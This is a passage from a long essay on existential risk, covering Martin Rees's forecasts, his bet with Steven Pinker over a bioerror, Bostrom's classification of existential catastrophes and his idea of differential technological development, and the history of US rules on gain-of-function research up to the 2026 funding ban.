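Rees also based his odds on environmental damage, which he considered much more probable than an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption. Tickell, a former diplomat who had long campaigned on climate change, agreed that the environment was getting worse but denied that this put civilization at risk. Relinquishment as Joy understood it, which meant stopping particular lines of research, would do little to prevent the damage, because millions of ordinary activities cause it.

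### Experiments with a tiny chance of disaster

Rees's most exotic dangers came from physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Others worried that an experiment might tear the fabric of space, and that the tear would spread at the speed of light.

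Rees thought such outcomes exceedingly unlikely, so they can have added almost nothing to his fifty-fifty estimate. He included them because they raise the question of who should decide whether to run an experiment that has real scientific value and a minute chance of destroying everything. If the chance were one in 50 million, the expected toll among the six billion people then alive would be 120 deaths. Few ethics committees would approve an experiment expected to kill 120 people who had not agreed to take part.

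According to Yetman, Rees believed that experiments of this kind should go ahead only with public approval. That would answer part of Senator Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar, where scientists set the rules in private. But a vote in New York, or even in the whole United States, would leave out most of the people at risk.

In *End of the world?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park agreed that the most important question in Rees's book was who decides. He also warned that, with enough imagination, people could connect almost any experiment to a disaster. That is a good reason to ask for a plausible mechanism for disaster before stopping an experiment, and physicists had at least described one for strangelets.

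### Slowing science down

One chapter of the book is titled "Slowing Science Down?", and Rees's answer was mostly no. According to Universe Today's *Book Review*, he thought it practically impossible to stop scientific development, because for every country that banned genetic research, another would support it. In a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Martin Rees encouraging scientific responsibility*, Rees wrote that if one country imposed rules alone, its most dynamic researchers and companies would leave for a more permissive one.

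Rees pointed out that a ban on an unethical experiment is worth having if it stops 90 per cent of cases, but even a worldwide ban on making a lethal virus is not reassuring unless it stops nearly all of them. He thought such rules had about as little chance of being enforced as the drug laws. Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, noted that nobody can foresee major discoveries or how people will use them, a difficulty Dertouzos had also raised against Joy.

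Rees still favoured some restraint. He wanted scientists to forgo risky or unethical experiments, and he told Vision he hoped people would "underplay those technologies that are most threatening" and put more effort into environmentally benign ones. This would redirect research rather than halt it, and it requires less agreement than Joy's plan because governments can do it through their own research budgets. Rees (2006) also warned in *Science may be 'running out of control'* that the popular fear of runaway science was itself dangerous, since it could become self-fulfilling if enough people believed it.

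Rees and Joy agreed about much of the danger but proposed different remedies. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge, while Rees expected the knowledge to spread and worried more about the people who might misuse it. He wanted to reduce their number, partly by narrowing the gap between rich and poor, and to watch for those who remained. Turney wrote that Rees was asking readers to tolerate surveillance of a kind previously found only in police states. Campbell likewise thought Rees seemed ready to contemplate the loss of freedom.

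Surveillance would have to be extraordinarily reliable to be much use against the threat Rees described. If 100 people tried to release a deadly germ over the century, and the police had a 99 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 100 would be only 37 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching them all would be about 90 per cent. Less inequality might mean fewer attempts, but some attackers have been well-off, and a loner with a private obsession may not care about inequality.

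Watching the public would also do nothing about honest mistakes. More openness in laboratories seems a better remedy for those. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a *New Statesman* article, Rees and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called for independent monitoring of laboratories that study lethal germs. They were less comfortable with openness about results, and thought, as Joy would have agreed, that research showing how to reconstruct a dangerous virus was "dangerous knowledge" if anything was.

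### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees put money on part of his forecast. In 2002 he predicted on Long Bets, a website for wagers about the future, that a single case of bioterrorism or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. He defined bioerror as an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Turney reported that Rees had staked $1,000 and hoped to lose.

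The bet was less gloomy than it sounded. Under its terms, which Ostertag quotes in *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties should ideally include victims who need hospital treatment as well as those who die. Turney and Campbell, however, both described it as a bet on a million deaths.

Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. He had written two books about long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease, and he gave several reasons for expecting to win:

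- An extreme event of a specific kind that has never happened before is unlikely to happen in any given period. The Rajneeshee cult had made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 without killing any, and the American anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five.
- Few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ.
- Complicated plots tend to go wrong.
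- Pessimists seem serious and responsible while optimists seem naive, which distorts public predictions.

Rees replied that steady progress can create false confidence. As in finance, one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gains, and the worst possible loss was growing.

Pinker had the better argument about terrorism. Rees had predicted that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. If a million people had the ability and one person in ten million had the desire, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. That estimate would be too optimistic if people with murderous intentions deliberately acquired the skills. It also does not cover accidents, and the question of an accident made the bet so hard to settle.

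COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties within the period. But Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome of the bet depended on whether the virus had come from animals, in the wild or at a market, or had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In the first week of January 2021, most experts thought it had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed by email that a laboratory leak was still possible and put off settling the bet.

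In 2022 they set a new deadline, the end of 2024. Rees would win if at least two public health agencies on a list of 11 had stated by then that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explained in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they took this test from Metaculus, a forecasting website, because their own terms were too vague.

The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, went through the list in December 2024 and found no agency that had taken such a position. The deadline passed without the two statements, so Pinker won under the agreed rule, though he acknowledged that this did not settle the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which meant he thought he had probably been wrong about the event itself. Rees also thought the odds had "tilted" toward a leak.

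The argument over the virus's origin has continued. In August 2026 Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to COVID-19, said he now considered a laboratory leak the most likely explanation, according to Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*. Rees told Ridley he hoped people would never find out what had happened in Wuhan, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China. His diplomatic concern is understandable, but the hope is odd for someone who wants the world to learn from laboratory accidents.

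The bet was about a much smaller disaster than the one in Rees's book, so even a clear win would have done little to support his fifty-fifty odds. Civilization survived the pandemic, which the World Health Organization estimated caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

### How reviewers received the book

Most reviewers took the warning seriously. Park called the chapters "brilliant essays", and Campbell hoped political leaders would read the book. Penguin quotes *Literary Review* as calling it "lucid, calm, profoundly well-informed". King's review in *The Spectator*, *Worst possible scenarios* (2003), recommended approaching the book with a stiff drink.

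Several favourable reviewers complained that Rees offered little by way of a solution. Turney thought the book lost focus as Rees's interest in cosmology took over. Universe Today's reviewer found that Rees's only real hope was human spaceflight, and objected that "the Earth is where I keep all my stuff". Joy had objected to space colonies on similar grounds.

Tickell doubted Rees's odds. He pointed to the long history of failed predictions of doom, and had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognised a problem. Those failures are a good reason to distrust people who predict doom, but they cannot show that civilization is safe, because nobody would survive to record that a prediction of extinction had been correct. Survivors can record the collapse of a society, however, and Tickell noted that of about 30 urban societies since the last ice age, only the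 present one remains.

Park accepted many of Rees's concerns but put the chance of gray goo at zero. He argued that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they stop when they run out of food. Rees also considered the danger remote, but he compared it to Pascal's wager, since a very small chance multiplied by the whole population can still be a large expected loss. That reasoning fails if the chance is zero, so they disagreed about whether anyone could be that sure.

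The most hostile review was a short one on Fourmilab (2003), the website of the programmer John Walker. It accused Rees of giving flattering labels to people he agreed with and dismissive ones to people he did not. For example, he called Bill Joy a co-founder of Sun Microsystems but Freeman Dyson a "futurist". The review also found a note that understated the number of protons and neutrons in a human body by 56 orders of magnitude. The correct number is roughly 10²⁸, so the error was probably a stray minus sign, which would make it 10⁻²⁸.

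### Later estimates of other disasters

Before Rees, Leslie had given a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five centuries, and in 2002 Bostrom had thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He attributed most of that risk to artificial intelligence (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in thirty), and put nuclear war and climate change at only about one in a thousand each.

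Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 forecasting tournament, count 169 forecasters, including 89 superforecasters. The table converts each estimate into the constant annual risk that would produce it, over 100 years for Ord's estimate and 78 years for the tournament's.

| Who | Event | Estimate | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilization fails to survive to 2100 | At least 50% | 0.7% |
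| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | About 17% | 0.18% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 9% | 0.12% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1% | 0.013% |

Rees and Ord could both be right. If civilization has an even chance of collapsing, and a collapse has a one-in-three chance of being permanent, the chance of a permanent collapse is one in six. Ord's total also includes disasters that Rees's odds might not cover, such as a stable worldwide tyranny under which civilization continues.

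The tournament's "catastrophe" is the closest match to Rees's event, but either could happen without the other. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans without ending European civilization, and a society could collapse slowly without a tenth of humanity dying in any five-year period. Even allowing for this difference, Rees was much more pessimistic than the typical expert in 2022, and the gap between him and the typical superforecaster was wider still. The tournament has the advantage of drawing on many people, some with good records on short-range questions. But nobody has a record of predicting the end of civilization, so its results are still judgements rather than measurements, despite the larger number of forecasters.

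Some recent warnings name an event without giving its odds. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* identified 17 threats, and that two of them, nuclear war and malicious use of AI, could wipe out humanity before 2100. "Could" fits any chance above zero, so we can't tell whether the commission is more or less worried than Ord.

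### The Cambridge centre

Rees's most lasting response to the problem was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which he founded in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype. It brings together scientists, philosophers and lawyers to study dangers that might end civilization or humanity. The centre cannot stop an experiment or inspect a laboratory, but its researchers can look for dangers before anyone has a commercial interest in denying them, and can advise governments that do have those powers.

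*The Era of Global Risk*, a book by CSER researchers and their colleagues, includes chapters on the safety of biotechnology, the history of research on AI safety and the military use of AI. Matthijs Maas, who compiled the list of abandoned technologies, contributed to it. CSER's page on Rees's own book, *Our Final Century*, repeats the old confusion about its subtitle by giving two versions, one asking whether civilization will survive the century and the other whether the human race will.

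Rees was still worried at 80. In *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022), he argued that the existential stakes were higher than ever, according to The Irish Times' *If Science Is to Save Us by Martin Rees* (2022). He named unregulated AI and the release of a laboratory-made bioweapon among the dangers, but still hoped that science would protect people from others, such as climate change and asteroids. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, he wrote that this was the first of the Earth's 45 million centuries in which one species could determine the future of the whole biosphere.

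## Bostrom's work on existential risk before the urn, 2002–2014

A year before Rees published his book, Bostrom (2002), then a philosopher at Yale, asked in *Existential Risks* which disasters humanity could never recover from. He had given an earlier version of the paper as a talk in April 2001, according to Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He thanked Bill Joy for discussions but mentioned Joy's essay only in a footnote, where he credited the controversy over it with drawing attention to some of the dangers.

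Bostrom sorted risks by scope, or how many people they affect, and by intensity, or how badly they affect them. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A global catastrophe counts as endurable if humanity could recover from it, so a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable, although many of its victims would not survive it.

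Risk also depends on what people know. Bostrom called the first atomic test the first man-made existential risk because some doubt remained at the time about whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even though it never could have. On this view, a good calculation can reduce a risk without changing anything physical.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, taking two of the names from a poem by T. S. Eliot. The definitions of three classes refer to "posthumanity", a society whose members have used technology to gain much greater abilities and much longer lives.

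| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases self-copying machines that consume the biosphere |
| Crunch | People survive but can never reach posthumanity | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow and undesirable form | One human mind, copied onto a computer and enhanced, takes over and imposes its own wishes |
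| Whimper | A posthuman civilization slowly and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends time on unproductive things such as play |

He also ranked the bangs roughly by likelihood, mainly to start a discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human mind) fourth, and engineered germs fifth.

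### An estimate without a deadline

Bostrom offered his 25 per cent chance of an existential disaster as a minimum, and thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. He wrote that one could estimate each danger separately and add up the results, or reason from general facts, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilizations, which might mean that most civilizations destroy themselves. But he published no calculation for the 25 per cent figure, which he called his subjective opinion.

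The estimate also had no time limit, as Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *The Future of Humanity*. Spread over one century, a 25 per cent risk is about 0.29 per cent a year, but over ten centuries it is a tenth of that, so nobody can say whether he was more or less worried than Ord. In the same paper he made the common mistake of applying Rees's even odds to humanity. He also gave a useful warning about all such figures, that scholars who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

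### Why a permanent halt would be a disaster

Joy could have accepted most of Bostrom's bangs, but not the idea behind the crunches. By Bostrom's definition, people who never developed an advanced technological civilization would have suffered an existential disaster even if they lived in peace for a million years. He concluded that without technology there would be no chance of avoiding such a disaster. This is true only because of how he defined the term, so it gives someone like Joy, who doubted that near-immortality was worth much risk, no reason to want posthumanity.

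Bostrom gave reasons in his 2013 paper, where he renamed this kind of disaster "permanent stagnation". Advanced technology could give enormous numbers of people very long and fulfilling lives. And a civilization that never left Earth would die when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, perhaps in a billion years. He compared humanity to a rocket in midair. Its pilot could save fuel by hovering, but the rocket would crash when the fuel ran out, so it would be safer to burn fuel faster and reach space.

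The rocket comparison is a good argument against halting technological development forever. But a rocket has fuel to hover for only minutes, while a society might pause some research for a century and then resume. Bostrom's definition does not count a temporary pause as an existential catastrophe.

His disagreement with Joy is therefore narrower than it looks. Joy wanted to stop only particular lines of research. But Bostrom expected biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, roughly Joy's three fields, to be the main routes to posthumanity, so giving up all of them permanently would probably be a crunch.

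### Controlling nanotechnology, by force if necessary

Bostrom still wanted very tight control of some technologies. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, that destructive replicators would be much easier to make than a defence against them, and that other laboratories would soon have assemblers too. He thought governments should then stop assemblers from spreading until a reliable defence was ready. They would have to restrict the machines' use temporarily and monitor everyone who had them, but they would not have to ban them.

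Bostrom argued that if a country refused to join, others should first try persuasion and pressure. If that failed, a coalition or a single powerful state should use force, even if the country had not yet attacked anyone. He considered developing such a technology without adequate regulation an act of aggression in itself, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted the attackers to use no more force than necessary and suggested they might compensate the country's people.

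This plan fills the most serious gap in Joy's proposal, which had no penalty for a government that carried on. But it depends on an accurate forecast. Bostrom assumed that everyone could see the danger, but real governments must rely on intelligence that may be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. If several states each feel entitled to strike alone, the most alarmed one will probably do so, an example of what Bostrom and two colleagues later called the unilateralist's curse.

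### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom thought a complete ban was unrealistic for most technologies. He wrote that preventing an invention is probably impossible if it is feasible and could make a lot of money, at least when it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a machine that copies itself in nature, because a single violation could be fatal.

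Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

An example shows why the order matters. Suppose a method for making a deadly virus would normally arrive in ten years, and an effective vaccine in twenty. For the ten years in between, anyone who learned the method could start a pandemic that nobody could stop. If the chance of a release is 3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one during that period is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent.

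Now suppose that governments use stricter rules to delay the method by five years and extra money to bring the vaccine forward by five. Both arrive in year fifteen, and the dangerous period disappears. The world has both inventions by year twenty in either case, but without these changes it has also run a one-in-four risk of disaster.

A weaker policy that shortened the dangerous period from ten years to four would also help, reducing the risk to about 11 per cent. Even a ban that is certain to fail eventually may be worth having if it lasts until the defence is ready.

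The idea is much older than Bostrom's name for it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of the Mohists, a school of philosophers in ancient China who tried to make aggressive war impractical by spreading knowledge of how to defend cities. Drexler's plan to build shields before anyone could misuse assemblers was similar.

### Which technologies protect people?

Bostrom's principle is useful only if people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, argues that well-informed people often disagree about this. Reagan's missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make the United States more willing to strike first. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) that a single person could carry out, while others see geoengineering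 as protection against global warming. A vaccine can also help an attacker who gives it only to his own side.

Two of the technologies that Bostrom wanted to promote in 2002 are now among the most disputed. One was surveillance, which he thought would help governments enforce necessary rules. He wanted the public to be able to monitor the people conducting it, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

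The other was superintelligence. Bostrom admitted it had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face them sooner or later. If superintelligence came before nanotechnology, it could help researchers develop defences soon after the first replicators. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen replies that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, in which case having it early would make matters worse. He suspects few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, although he has begun to think it may be essential.

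In *Technological revolutions*, Bostrom (2007) acknowledged that the long-term effects of such revolutions are unpredictable. The best reply to Nielsen is that governments can start with the clear cases and do not need to classify every invention. Nielsen agrees that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, and recommends that independent people with different views keep reassessing the harder ones. This makes the principle workable for vaccines and sensors, but it gives little guidance on superintelligence, where a mistake would matter most.

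Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, cite climate change as evidence that governments can influence when technologies are developed. Low-emission technologies can replace polluting ones, so promoting them reduces harm without a ban. The example is encouraging, but the danger was already well understood. A government that wanted to prepare for assemblers in 2002 would have had much less evidence to work from.

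Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed partial bans too quickly. A lock will not stop a determined burglar, but it is still worth having. Public opposition to nuclear power probably made some kinds of reactor too expensive to build, even though no law banned them. A technology's commercial potential is therefore not fixed, and governments can reduce it through liability rules, taxes or delay.

Another possible policy is to speed up everything. *Differential technological development*, a forum post, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that past progress has generally improved both people's lives and their ability to cope with problems, so more of it should be valuable. But in the virus example, doubling the speed of both inventions would still leave five years without a vaccine. The shorter gap would be an improvement only if the attackers did not speed up as well.

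### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered how much would be lost by delaying space settlement if future people matter as much as present ones. He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time. Since a century has about three billion seconds, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

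Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, although this seems like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is as much as we would gain by raising the chance of having that future at all by one percentage point. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction rather than from delay, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes.

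This argument supports very long pauses in developing dangerous technologies, provided that the pauses make the future safer and eventually end. It also counts heavily against a permanent halt. If only people now alive count, the justified delay is much shorter. In the earlier calculation about Max More's argument, a one-year delay in ending death was worthwhile only if it reduced the risk by about one percentage point. By Bostrom's estimate, the same reduction would justify a delay of ten million years.

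Bostrom recognised that people who care mainly about existing individuals would have to balance safety against speed. Extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, but slow progress would also let people die of old age before new technology could save them. Better forecasts would therefore not resolve much of the dispute between Joy's supporters and his critics, because it is about whose lives to count.

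Very large numbers can also seem to justify almost anything. In 2013 Bostrom assumed that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which allows about 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. A government could use this calculation to defend a war that killed 50 million people, and nobody could check whether the war had reduced the risk by that much.

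Bostrom did not want readers to apply the arithmetic mechanically. He called his principle, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb, and said there were other moral aims. He also acknowledged unresolved problems in reasoning about extremely small chances. He warned that leaders might use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or oppressive policing, and so increase existential risk overall.

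That last point is a good reply to most abuses. The chance that a major war or a police state would itself lead to permanent disaster is almost certainly greater than one in 100 million. But the point would not restrain a leader who sincerely believed the benefits were larger.

The case is safer without the huge numbers. If the superforecasters were right to give extinction a 1 per cent chance by 2100, the expected loss in a population of eight billion would be 80 million people. That would justify a great deal of effort, but not unlimited sacrifice.

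### Whether people will eventually invent everything

In 2009 Bostrom stated his technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If they neglect one route to a capability, they may find another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a small effort is enough.

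The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. France gave up its hovertrains, one of the cases on Maas's list, but got fast travel from high-speed rail anyway. Many cancelled projects are therefore consistent with the conjecture.

Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to achieve, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Both would be hard to demonstrate, because a believer can always say that an invention is still to come. The conjecture is plausible for technologies that many people want, but nobody has shown that it is true in general.

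If it is true, Joy's plan to limit some kinds of knowledge could only delay the capabilities he feared, unless nearly all research stopped, and Bostrom had already classed a permanent stop as an existential disaster. On his view, people therefore cannot rely on avoiding a dangerous capability forever, and should concentrate on what they can still affect, including when it arrives and how well prepared they are. In *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted on the web page *differential technology development*, he added that it also matters who develops a technology and "in what context".

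The conjecture is less damaging to bans on using a technology because, as Bostrom noted, people who gain a capability may not use it. Many governments could make biological weapons and choose not to. This is reassuring only while few people have the capability.

He also wrote that permanent relinquishment would require enough people to turn against a technology that others wanted, and to stop every country and underground group from pursuing it. The policy would then have to last for tens of thousands of years. Worldwide surveillance or mind control might make this possible, but would change human life so much that it would defeat the purpose of preserving it. These objections are strong against giving up a technology forever, but much weaker against a 50-year moratorium while researchers work on a defence.

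### A single decision-maker

Any worldwide limit needs a way to deal with governments that refuse it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the main features of its territory, including taxes.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It could leave most decisions to its members, as a liberal democracy does. The atomic authority proposed in 1946 would not have been a singleton, because it would have controlled only nuclear materials and relied on independent states to respond to a violation.

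A singleton could solve problems that rival states cannot. It could end an arms race, for example, because no government would have to fear that another was secretly continuing. But if it turned bad, the whole civilization would turn bad with it. Today, people in a badly run country can emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour, and other states may overtake it or intervene. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and better surveillance might make it impossible to overthrow.

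Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. As historical evidence, he cited the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international organisations. That trend holds over thousands of years, but it has not been steady. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

By 2013 Bostrom had combined several of these ideas in the metaphor of an urn from which people draw inventions. He wrote that if they keep drawing before they have effective global coordination, surveillance or limits on dangerous information, they may eventually draw a "black ball". At that stage he meant something easy to make that causes extremely widespread harm and has no effective defence. In a footnote he warned that monitoring everyone, or censoring information indefinitely, would create serious existential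 risks, such as a repressive world government that nobody could remove.

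## Why scientists' self-restraint came to look insufficient, 2001–2018

Before 2001, an American biologist who wanted to make a germ more dangerous needed little more than a grant, approval from a local safety committee and a journal willing to publish the results. By 2026 the federal government refused to fund any such work. Officials took over these decisions from scientists in stages, usually after an attack, an accident or an alarming paper.

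### An attack from inside the profession

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for decades on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, where the army had once made biological weapons. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

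If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attack weakens the case for relying on scientists' consciences. His job was to protect people from anthrax, and an oath like the one Joy proposed would hardly have stopped him.

In 2002 Congress required laboratories to register any germs or toxins they held that were on an official list of "select agents", and ordered background checks on everyone who handled them. The checks look for things like serious criminal convictions, so they are better at keeping out strangers than at spotting a trusted colleague who has become dangerous. Ivins kept his access to anthrax for years after the law passed. Bostrom later recommended monitoring the staff of some biological laboratories as well as checking their backgrounds, which might catch such a person but would also mean watching many innocent people.

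Vetting may have made research more expensive too. Beatrice Dias and colleagues calculated in 2010 that the cost of each published paper on live anthrax or Ebola had risen two- to fivefold. Some of that rise may have come from the large increase in biodefence funding rather than from the rules.

### The 1918 flu genome

In 2004 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise it on dual-use biology. The board faced a hard case the next year, when federal and university scientists reconstructed the flu virus that had killed some 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. It unanimously supported publication, and the health department put the full genome in a public database. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the research even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified it.

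Kurzweil wanted the government to take down the 1918 flu genome, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). Eight days later he and Joy made the case together in *The New York Times*. They called publication "extremely foolish" because the genome was "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2005). They thought it worse than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because a virus requires no plutonium or enriched uranium and could kill far more people than a single bomb.

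Their fairly modest alternative, in a passage reposted on the mailing list Politech, was that scientists could publish particular findings and share the complete genome only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted scientific organisations to agree on international limits and, as the Foresight Institute noted, called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

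Joy and Kurzweil had disagreed about giving up whole fields, but both opposed publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus. Their objection came late, because researchers had already published five of the virus's eight gene segments and nobody could recall copies of the rest once people had downloaded them. The reconstructed virus also proved useful. In 2010 scientists reported that the vaccine against the 2009 swine flu protected mice from the 1918 strain, which made the published genome less dangerous than Joy and Kurzweil had feared.

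### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and what warning signs to look for in nature.

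That December the advisory board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the methods, something it had never done before. In March 2012 it reversed itself, endorsing Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Officials had also failed to find a workable way, under export and freedom-of-information laws, to send the full text only to approved scientists. Joy and Kurzweil had proposed that kind of selective sharing for the 1918 genome.

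One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce its result. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to publish. He objected, but applied for one and received it.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers also announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed the month before the American government released new rules in February 2013. The pause held because few laboratories could do the work and their leaders all knew one another. But it began after both teams had finished their experiments, so it did nothing about the results that had caused the alarm.

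### From a funding pause to a ban

Scientists call experiments that give a germ new abilities "gain-of-function" research. In the summer of 2014, several accidents made people doubt that even the best laboratories could do such work safely. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and it sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus.

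That October the White House stopped new funding for work that might make the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists to halt existing projects voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted case-by-case review. A panel in the health department would judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

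The government could withhold only its own money. In January 2018, Canadian researchers funded by a drug company published their reconstruction of horsepox, a smallpox relative believed to be extinct. They hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Two journals had rejected the paper before a third accepted it.

According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the COVID-19 pandemic and worries about American-funded work in Wuhan prompted wider rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the new policy an A minus. He was disappointed that the public would learn few details about risky projects.

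The 2024 rules took effect in May 2025, the same month President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. His administration issued that policy in July 2026. It replaced the 2024 rules and banned federal funding for such research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition. The policy (United States Government, 2026) covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks or risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. It therefore bars federal funding for rebuilding the 1918 virus, and a footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms with reversed molecules.

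A project that might fall under the ban goes through several hands:

1. The researcher states in writing whether it could have a banned outcome.
2. A panel at the researcher's institution, with at least five expert members, assesses the risks and benefits.
3. A single national board reviews borderline cases and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

Scientists still judge their own projects first, but the government can now check their statements. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless, and a violation can cost a researcher or an institution federal funding for up to five years. The policy calls the board an "independent third-party review body", although federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it.

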